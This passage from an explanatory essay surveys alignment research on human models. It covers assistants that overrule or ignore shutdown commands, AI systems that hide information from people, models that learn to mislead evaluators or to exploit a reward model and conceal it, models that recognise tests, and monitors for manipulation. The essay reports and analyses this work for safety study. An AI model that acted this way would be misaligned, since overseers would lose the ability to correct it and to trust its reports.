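The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predicted choice probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's real ones $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant $c$ is larger when actions distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. Halving the average divergence therefore halves the upper bound on the average squared error in the reward parameters.

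The condition is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that once raising the reward for something has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it sounds safe to assume.

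Hong and colleagues then tested the pattern in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The simulated players had realistic faults, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence that the craft would go where they steered it. For the last test, the researchers recorded ten people and trained a clone to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards this clone, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sudden jumps.

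These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which nobody can do for a real person. The experiments show that a better model would help if one were available.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticised how Hong and colleagues measured error. Suppose a person values quiet at 0.01 and a system infers −0.01. The numbers are close, but the system will always choose a noisy room over a quiet one. If it had inferred 1, its error would have been much larger, but it would have chosen correctly. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They also object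 that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds.

Using their own measure, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Both this result and that of Hong and colleagues can be right, because Skalse and Abate ask what an algorithm can guarantee, which a single bad case can disprove, while Hong and colleagues mostly ask what tends to happen. Improving a human model will probably improve the inferred preferences on average, but a developer with a fairly good model can't conclude that the inferred preferences are fairly good. Hong and colleagues also warn that if someone relies on their guarantee where its condition fails, the inference could be catastrophically bad without anyone knowing.

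### When a confident system stops deferring

People could catch such errors if the system accepted correction, and assistance games are supposed to make sure it does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that an assistant unsure of its goal treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. But if the person is likely to choose badly, the assistant may ignore the command.

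A small calculation shows where the line falls. An assistant is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person if it has understood her goal and −10 if it hasn't. It can go ahead, or it can ask and let her veto the action, which is worth 0. Say it has understood her with probability $p$, and she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Going ahead is worth $10p-10(1-p)=10(2p-1)$ on average. Asking is worth $10p(1-e)-10(1-p)e=10(p-e)$. Asking is better exactly when

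$$e<1-p$$

The assistant should ask the person when the person is wrong less often than it is. At $p=0.6$, it should ask anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, and at $p=0.95$, only people who err less than 5% of the time. This rule is sensible if the assistant has both error rates right, but its confidence $p$ comes from the human model. In the wall example, the assistant was almost 99% sure of the wrong goal, so under this rule it would overrule a builder it expected to be wrong just 2% of the time.

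*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of this in which a person gives a robot an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, a robot that works out what she wants can do better than one that always obeys. For instance, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. As the robot learns more, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

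Milli and colleagues then tested wrong models in simulations with ten possible actions at each step. When they removed some of the features that the person cared about from the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose a car's model covers speed and fuel, and its passenger gets carsick on winding roads. If she orders a route that is slower and uses more fuel, no combination of preferences about speed and fuel can explain the order, so the car treats it as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually learned what the person wanted. The researchers therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

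The effect of a wrong model also depends on how the robot infers preferences. Suppose a robot is initially 80% sure its owner wants coffee rather than tea, and she orders tea. Getting the right drink is worth 1 to her. If the robot assumes that $\beta$ is 3, the order raises the probability that she wants tea from 20% to about 83%, and the robot makes tea. If it assumes that $\beta$ is 1, the probability rises only to about 40%, and it makes coffee. A simpler robot, which ignores its initial beliefs and acts on whatever preferences best explain her orders, makes tea in both cases. Milli and colleagues proved that a wrong $\beta$ never changes what this simpler robot does. It is therefore safer when $\beta$ is wrong, although the first robot is optimal when its model is right.

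Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The simpler robot should nearly always agree with a person's first order, so it obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it would have chosen to follow a first order on its own judgment. If it would have done so too rarely, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. The test worked well in the simulations.

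In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) doubted that this kind of check goes far enough. In his main example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the system counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. In the 5% of cases where the system has this error and the risky action is in fact worth −50, it takes that action even when told to shut down, because its mistaken values give it no reason to obey. These cases lower the average outcome by 2.5, while all the others together can raise it by at most 1.9.

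This example differs slightly from the ones above because the error is in the reward function, not in the model of how people choose. Carey argues that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. He also describes a system that would pass the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. The system represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it perfectly predicts a person who repeatedly chooses the good one, then performs the bad one forever.

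A defender of assistance games can correctly answer that these systems were overconfident, since they assigned zero probability to the error they contained. A system that accounted for every possible error would keep its reason to defer. Carey replies that doing so would take far too much computation, so real systems will use shortcuts, which may contain errors of their own.

Carey prefers an override that doesn't depend on the human model, a small piece of code that shuts the system down on command and is simple enough for someone to verify. In his example, the override raises the best expected result from below zero to 0.9. It stops working if the system can get around the button. Rewarding the system for being shut down, so that it is indifferent to shutdown, helps only if avoiding the button has some disadvantage for the system. Carey doesn't solve this problem. He still seems right on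 the main point, that a shutdown button shouldn't rely on the human model being right, because the button is there for cases in which everything else has failed.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Deference also depends on whether the assistant knows what the person has observed. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including this one. Without that knowledge, the assistant can't tell whether the person wants it to stop because she dislikes what it did or because she has misread the situation.

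Learning from feedback has the same difficulty. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, which looked the same on screen. A system that assumes those ratings are accurate learns that people want the hand in front of the ball. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that judges with a partial view create two risks for RLHF. One is deceptive inflating, in which a system makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding error messages. The other is overjustification, in which it wastes effort on proving to the judge that it did well.

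In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré propose modeling what the judge believes. If the system knows that the judge thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute the good rating to grasping. In their formal version, every course of events has certain features, and the judge likes each feature to some degree. Her rating is the sum of those degrees, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. Given enough ratings and an accurate record of her beliefs, the system can work out how much she likes each feature.

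Ratings don't always show how much the judge values each feature. Suppose she believes, in every video, that the hand either both grasped and lifted the ball or did neither. If she gives a 10 for doing both, she might value each at 5, or lifting at 10 and grasping at 0. If she also gives a 4 to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball without lifting it, then grasping is worth 4 and lifting is worth 6. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains, and they prove that it is complete when the judge's beliefs across all the observations cover every combination of features that can really occur.

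Nobody has a full list of the features that people think in, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. The system can use different features if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true belief model allows, and if its own version is complete. They suggest that the internal features of a large AI model might work, since these may translate into human concepts fairly simply. The proposal is preliminary, and its support so far is theoretical.

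Belief modelling is easier to check than guesses about biases based on behaviour, because a researcher can ask the judge whether she thought the hand was holding the ball and check her answer against the simulation. There is no similar check on what she ultimately wants. The method also still relies on the assumption that her ratings follow from her beliefs and values in the way the formula describes, and it gives the system a detailed record of what its overseer fails to notice.

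Emmons and colleagues studied assistance games in which the assistant shares the person's goals exactly, but each of them sees only part of the situation. They found three reasons why the assistant might still keep information from the person.

An assistant may interfere with what a person sees because it has something to tell her and no other way to do it. For example, if they have agreed that a blank screen means danger, the assistant can warn her only by blanking a screen that was showing something useful. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by its single actions. However, that solution might require the person to follow an unnatural code.

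An assistant may also hide information to find out what someone likes. A diner who can see the ratings of two dishes may order the higher-rated one. If the assistant hides the ratings, her order reveals her own taste. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide them if she can tell it what she likes.

The third reason comes from the Boltzmann rule. Suppose treatment A is always better than treatment B, by 1 unit for half of all patients and by 9 units for the other half, and a test shows which half a patient belongs to. Without the test result, a patient who chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ sees an average advantage of 5 units for A and picks the worse treatment 0.7% of the time. If the test shows that A's advantage for her is only 1 unit, she picks the worse treatment 27% of the time, and if it shows 9 units, she almost never does. Seeing the result therefore raises her average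 error rate from 0.7% to about 13%, so an assistant acting in her best interest will hide it.

If the patient isn't a Boltzmann chooser and would have reasoned that A is better either way, the assistant has hidden her test result needlessly, a kind of harm that a better human model would prevent. But if the Boltzmann model describes her correctly, the assistant hides the result because its human model is accurate.

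## Whether human approval still shows that an answer is good

If a system's human model lets it predict what its checkers will approve of, their approval may no longer be much evidence that its work is good. Kumar and Garrabrant put this first among their reasons for caution.

### Auditing a transit system

Suppose developers have built the transit planner but aren't completely sure it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, sealed off from the outside world, on data about an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking network, with figures and arguments to support it. The developers have to decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

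*Thoughts on Human Models* argues that human approval is better evidence of quality when the system doesn't model people. If developers ask a system to design a transit network, they may have no way to judge the design except by examining it. Some designs look good to a careful reader but would work badly, and these may be easier to produce than good ones. A system that knows about transit but nothing about its readers would produce such a design only by accident, so a design that looks good probably is good. A system that has learned what readers approve of can also get approval by exploiting what they overlook, and the readers can't easily tell when it has. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, so that the higher the score, the less it shows about the student's knowledge of the subject.

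They conclude that developers need an independent audit. An audit is independent if the system had no information about the auditors' errors and nobody optimised the system against the audit.

Kumar and Garrabrant explain the loss of independence using mutual information. When a system uses a human model, they write, its outputs share more information with the human judgement that audits them. But some shared information is harmless, and even necessary. Good designs and the verdicts of competent auditors ought to go together, and as Rohin Shah pointed out, any system that satisfies people's preferences has some information about them. The harmful part is information about the auditors' mistakes, which we could write as

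$$I(S;E\mid T)$$

Here $S$ is the trained system, $E$ is the pattern of errors that the auditors make, and $T$ is everything the system could know about transit itself. The quantity is zero if someone who already knows $T$ would learn nothing from studying the system about which flaws the auditors miss. Nobody can measure it directly. A comment on Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* points out that this would require repeating the whole training process in many worlds where people are different.

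### How much approval shows

It is easier to calculate what a loss of independence would do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved design is good is

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})+P(\text{approved}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}$$

As an illustration, suppose 10% of the system's designs are good, and auditors approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 90 of the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones, so an approved design has a 67% chance (90/135) of being good. Now suppose the system has learned what auditors overlook, and 60% of its bad designs look good to the auditors. They then approve 540 bad designs along with the same 90 good ones, and the chance that an approved design is good falls to 14% (90/630).

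| Designs that are good | Bad designs that look good | Probability that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |

The same loss can be expressed in bits. When 10% of designs are good, learning whether a particular design is good takes 0.47 bits on average. The first audit supplies about 0.27 bits and the second about 0.03.

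Shah agreed that, other things being equal, audits that are less independent increase the risk. His main reply was that this effect is far smaller than the effect of a training scheme that makes the system more likely to be aligned. The third row of the table illustrates this. If a better scheme raises the share of good designs from 10% to 50%, an approved design is good with probability 60%, even though the audit is as weak as before. To get back to 67%, the scheme would have to raise the share to 57%.

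Shah's reply is right about the probabilities, but the developers also need to find out whether their training scheme works. In the second row, the auditors approve 63% of all designs. If the developers wrongly believed that only 5% of bad designs get through, they would infer from this approval rate that about 68% of the designs were good, and that an approved design was 97% likely to be good. An approved design is in fact only 14% likely to be good. A better training scheme can make up for a weak audit, but the developers will find it harder to tell which scheme is better if the audit is weak.

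The argument is much stronger against a model of the auditors than against other human models, such as a forecast of how many people will ride each line.

### Selection by repeated debugging

Avoiding human models doesn't make an audit fully independent. If the auditors find a flaw, the developers will probably fix the system and try again. Over many versions, this favours systems whose flaws the auditors don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and contrast it with in-loop optimisation, where the system's own training or search pushes towards approval. They consider the in-loop kind much worse because it acts far more often.

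A rough count supports them. Twenty rounds of debugging, each ending in a pass or a fail, reveal at most 20 bits about what auditors notice. A reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons could contain up to 50,000 bits about it, and a training process can query that model without limit. The gap is smaller in practice, since auditors usually explain their rejections, and an explanation conveys more than one bit.

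This problem arises when developers change the system between attempts in ways that raise the share of bad designs that look good. Asking an unchanged system for another design does not cause it. In the first row of the table, the first design the auditors approve has a 67% chance of being good, however many they rejected before it.

### The guarded vault

A system can also learn to predict its judges instead of reporting what it knows. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. In the simplest case, developers train a system to answer questions honestly, but it learns instead to say what a human would say. More broadly, the term covers any policy that games the training signal.

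*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), analyses the problem using the example of an AI system that protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a building called the SmartVault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the developers train a model to predict those judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

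Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look perfect. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The developers want to get this information by asking whether the diamond is still there.

The developers could add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They don't know the right answers in the hard cases, so they can train it only on easy ones, such as scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it still answers honestly on the hard ones.

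Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training because they give the same answers to the easy questions. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and works out whether a person would call it "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If someone steals the diamond and hacks the camera without leaving a visible trace, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

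The simulator might be easier to learn for three reasons. First, the training answers come from people, who make mistakes. If they mislabel 10 questions out of 1,000, a perfectly honest translator scores 99% and a perfect simulator scores 100%. Second, a system may already need a model of people to predict a world with people in it, and *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* warns that it could reuse this model to answer questions. Third, the translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, which could take a lot of computation if the two are very different, while the simulator only has to reproduce human reasoning.

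ARC later ran a contest for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulator would keep giving the reassuring answer that the footage suggests. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. If a person who saw the footage would be 95% sure that the diamond was there, a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "no" 5% of the time. Its answers would vary, but they wouldn't reveal the tampering. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, so is this randomised version.

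Another proposal from 2021 uses two groups of labellers, one quick and one careful. Developers train the system on the quick group's answers, then test it on harder questions where the two groups disagree. A system that imitates the quick labellers will fail, but one that has learned to predict the careful labellers could pass without being honest.

More cameras would help with the vault, and Christiano and colleagues approve of installing them. But they doubt that cameras would be enough against a sufficiently capable system, and they think it unwise to build a system that searches for ways around every new camera.

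The argument doesn't show that training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and they think honest translation may be the most natural way to answer. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, so a plausible counterexample is enough for them to reject a method. Finding out how often the failure will happen requires experiments.

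### Finding knowledge that a model doesn't report

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, across 12 datasets. They did this to create a gap between the information the models held internally and the answers they gave. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out the correct answers.

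They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the two contexts scored 0.95 and 0.55, for instance, the probe would have reached about 0.91. On questions harder than those it was trained on, it recovered 75%. A separate method for detecting unusual internal activity flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

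These results are encouraging, because the vault problem also requires going from easy questions to harder ones. But in these experiments people could check the answers to the harder questions too, and the models had learned to make errors in response to a simple cue added late in training. A reporter that had learned to simulate people from the start might be harder to read.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the gap between a model's knowledge and its reports is now an empirical matter. It cites findings from 2022 that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find information about truth in a model's activations without labelled examples. The paper's method varies how good the evaluator is during training, then asks the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. This relies on the model's knowledge of evaluators,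 which Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer it not to have. The 2022 findings support the claim that models know things they don't reliably say, but they are not evidence that training on human answers has turned models into human simulators.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes it harder for people to recognise wrong answers. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then compared the models' outputs before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

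Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five people recruited online judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

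| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. In the first setting, people ended up doing worse than chance. The last column of the table is the most relevant to audits because it measures how often bad work looks good. If that rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% in the transit example, the probability that an approved design is good would fall from 25% to 17%.

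The evaluators were no less careful after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Yet most evaluators judged less accurately, including 90% of those who judged programs. The arguments written after RLHF were more consistent, and people found their made-up evidence more convincing. The programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximise actual correctness. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

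### The failed replication

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work and found serious problems in the code. They describe these in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. During training on the reading task, the reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check an answer against the text. The system being trained saw only the beginning of each passage. According to GPT-4o, which the critics used to check the shortened passages, 86–88% of them didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

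A system in this position can only learn to sound right. When the critics repeated the original training, the system gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then reran the general-reward setting with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes, including letting the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup. With enough information, the system improved its score by getting better at the task.

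The rerun doesn't establish why the original result appeared. When the critics removed the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. So the new model or the step-by-step reasoning may also have mattered. The critics write at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. They also reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

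Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to avoid it. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stand by their conclusion, but accept that it is debatable where unintended deception begins.

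The critics seem right that the reading results provide little evidence about competent RLHF. The results are still informative about what happens when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the situation the audit argument describes. They don't demonstrate a human simulator, because a system that never saw the relevant part of the passage didn't know the answer and so couldn't withhold it.

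The programming result is stronger evidence. Training cut off about a third of the programming problems too, and it limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward in the programming experiment was a weak test that resembled what people do, and training produced programs that passed people's weak tests.

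Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. On programs from their own model, it did little better than chance. Perhaps the model had no internal record that its programs were wrong for any probe to find. Either way, probes that work on deliberately altered models may not work on models that mislead people without being trained to.

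### Exploiting a reward model

The rerun is also a useful test of reward-model over-optimisation, the pattern Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in which proxy scores rise while true scores fall. The reading task has known answers, so it doesn't need a second reward model to provide the true scores. The score and the accuracy diverged in the original setup but rose together in the corrected one. At least over the amount of training in the study, the outcome depended on how the developers set up the task, including how much of the text the two models could see.

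In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that four teams of people had investigated earlier that year. The original developers had trained the model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. The rebuilt model was released with its training data so that other researchers can test auditing methods on it.

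This case shows that a model can exploit a reward model's errors and hide that it is doing so. The developers produced this behavior deliberately, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to it. But because researchers know the hidden objective, they can score an audit against it rather than rely on the auditors' confidence.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use other AI models to check AI systems, because human checking is slow and expensive. A second checker helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the first row of the transit example had a second auditor that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors. A design that both approved would have a 97% chance of being good. If half of the bad designs that fool the first auditor also fooled the second, the chance would be 78%. If the two always agreed, the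 chance would stay at 67%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their starting point was

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

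Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes are unrelated. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 91%, $k$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model prefers, and how strongly.

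Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, relying on their own knowledge instead of an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models are also more similar to the judges. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were all statistically significant. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

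Similarity also limits what a model can learn from another model's labels. In 12 pairings of a weaker supervisor with a stronger student, the student gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more.

Choosing a judge from another company may not help for long. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They used only multiple-choice questions for this comparison and can't say what causes the trend. Nobody has shown that making models less similar, without making them less capable, would fix the bias in judging.

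These errors overlap even though no model was optimised against its judge. The same could happen with human auditors. Goel and colleagues cite earlier signs that image classifiers trained on more data make mistakes more like people's. If an AI transit planner learned from human planners and made the same mistakes, its reviewers would tend to miss them, even if it had no model of the reviewers and nobody had rewarded it for approval. So an audit can fail because the system shares the auditors' blind spots, as well as because it has learned what those blind spots are.

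### Systems that recognise a test

The transit audit also relies on the system behaving in the sandbox as it would in the real city. Since 2025, AI developers and outside testers have reported that advanced language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some mention the test in their written reasoning. Some experiments have found that models behave better when they recognise a test.

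To recognise a test, a system needs information about how people design them. An invented city may have suspiciously tidy data, or present a temptation that a safety researcher would think of. If the system notices that it is being tested, the auditors may judge every design in the sandbox correctly and still learn little about what it will do afterwards. In terms of the Bayes example, the share of good designs would be higher in the sandbox than in the real city.

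An audit can still be useful when a system recognises that it is being tested, because the system may behave just as well outside the sandbox. But its good behaviour in the sandbox would look the same as that of a system that changes once it leaves.

### Withholding a human model for testing

An audit could stay independent if the auditors had a human model that the developers didn't. Critch and Krueger (2020) raise this possibility in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they discuss the side effects of research on human thinking. An independent safety-testing institution would keep precise human models to itself and, as a regulatory check, use them to simulate how people respond to new AI systems built by companies or governments. For the transit planner, it might simulate how passengers would use the network or how city officials would react to the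 planner's advice.

This requires only that the tester's human model contain details that neither the system under test nor its developers have, so the system can have a human model of its own. Critch and Krueger argue that publishing precise models would remove this advantage, because developers could then tune their systems to pass the test.

The proposal fails if developers can work out the withheld model. That seems a more serious weakness now than in 2020, because companies have trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing and have records of how people use their products. A testing institution would probably know less about people than the companies it was testing. It could still keep its scenarios and scoring rules secret, but developers would learn a little about them from every result, as they do in repeated debugging. Introducing new scenarios and limiting how often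 a developer can resubmit a system would both slow this down.

The tester's model of passengers also has to be accurate. If the simulated passengers accept long waits that real passengers would refuse, a bad network could pass even if no one gamed the test. Critch and Krueger mention the idea only briefly and don't explain how such an institution would check its own models.

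## How close predicting people is to manipulating them

A system that knows what its auditors overlook could get a bad transit plan past them, and it could use the same kind of knowledge to manipulate anyone it talks to. Manipulation means changing what people believe, want or do by means they would reject if they understood them. Kumar and Garrabrant called human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". They thought a good psychological model of people would make manipulation much easier, because a system could use it to work out which loopholes people miss and how they would react to different behaviour.

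Design space means the range of systems that developers might end up building. Two designs are close if a few bugs or misunderstandings could turn one into the other. The first very capable system will probably differ a little from what its developers intended, so they want nearby designs to be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that systems that predict people accurately are close to systems that manipulate them.

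Saying that prediction is "close" to manipulation can mean two things. A system built to predict people may drift into manipulating them, or someone watching the system may be unable to detect which of the two it is doing. Either can be true without the other. If the transit planner started offering bribes to city officials, it would have drifted a long way, but anyone who read its messages would notice. If it instead wrote a leaflet for residents, with the shorter journey times on the front and two years of roadworks on the back, it might not have drifted at all, but nobody could tell from the leaflet whether it was informing residents or manipulating them.

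### Drawing the line around all reasoning about people

By 2021, Garrabrant had come to prefer an argument about oversight that the 2019 essay had left out. He still thought prediction was close to manipulation, in that a system could drift from one into the other. But he put more weight on the idea that overseers could enforce a ban on all reasoning about people more easily than a ban on manipulation, because violations would be easier to detect.

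A monitor for manipulation could raise far fewer false alarms on a system whose work doesn't require reasoning about people, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 10 of a system's 10,000 pieces of work involve manipulation, and the monitor catches 9 of them. If the system gives people advice, nearly all its work involves reasoning about people, so the monitor has to separate honest reasoning about them from manipulative reasoning. If it wrongly flags 5% of the honest work, it raises about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all alarms are real. If the system designs transistors, the monitor only has to detect whether the system is reasoning about people at all. Suppose this is so much easier that it wrongly flags only 0.01% of the honest work. It then raises about one false alarm, and about 90% of all alarms are real.

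Garrabrant therefore proposed that overseers draw a line that excludes the bad behaviour and allows enough good behaviour to get the world through the most dangerous period. He thought it would be very hard to draw a line that separated all good behaviour from all bad behaviour. He suggested letting a system think about things like better transistors, scanning technology and quantum computers, and stopping it if it starts thinking about people. He knew this would also rule out a lot of harmless reasoning about people, and he was prepared to accept that.

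A commenter on the essay suggested that the line between mastering a subject and tricking the judge might be easier to see in transistor design than in dealing with people. Clear communication has a lot in common with skilled persuasion, and skilled persuasion with trickery, so good ways of dealing with people shade gradually into bad ones. Mastering transistor design is quite separate from tricking the judge, so a system that switched to trickery would stand out.

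The line may have to exclude reasoning about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals, as well as reasoning about people. A system with no information about humans could still use such reasoning to attack whoever was running its sandbox. Garrabrant found this less frightening than reasoning about people but still frightening, and Shah agreed that anyone who drew such a line should probably exclude reasoning about agents. Garrabrant didn't know whether a system could do anything very powerful without it. If it couldn't, the line would also exclude the work it was meant to allow.

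Shah accepted that overseeing a system is harder when its task is close to manipulation. He was more hopeful about the overseers' tools, which include testing the system on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, looking inside the network for concepts related to deception, and checking what it would have done in other situations. As those tools improve, there is less reason to avoid human models altogether.

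### A police analyst and the perfect crime

The best-known objection to the drift claim is a story a commenter posted under the 2019 essay. Taylor, a data scientist for a local police department, notices that detectives waste time on crimes nobody ever solves, and wants to train a logistic regression on the crime database to predict which cases are solvable. The commenter asked whether we should warn Taylor that this model is too close in design space to one that attempts the perfect crime, and thought the idea sounded like magical thinking.

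The commenter is right about Taylor's model. A logistic regression multiplies facts about a case by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. It has no goal that an unsolved crime would serve, it doesn't consider possible actions, and it can only output a number. Making its predictions more accurate wouldn't change any of this.

But somebody could add them. If $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted probability that the police solve a crime with features $x$, a criminal could search for the crime they are least likely to solve:

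$$x^*=\arg\min_x \hat p(x)$$

This takes a few lines of code, and most of the criminal's program would be Taylor's. The program might work poorly because Taylor's model learned from crimes that people happened to commit and could be badly wrong about unusual ones.

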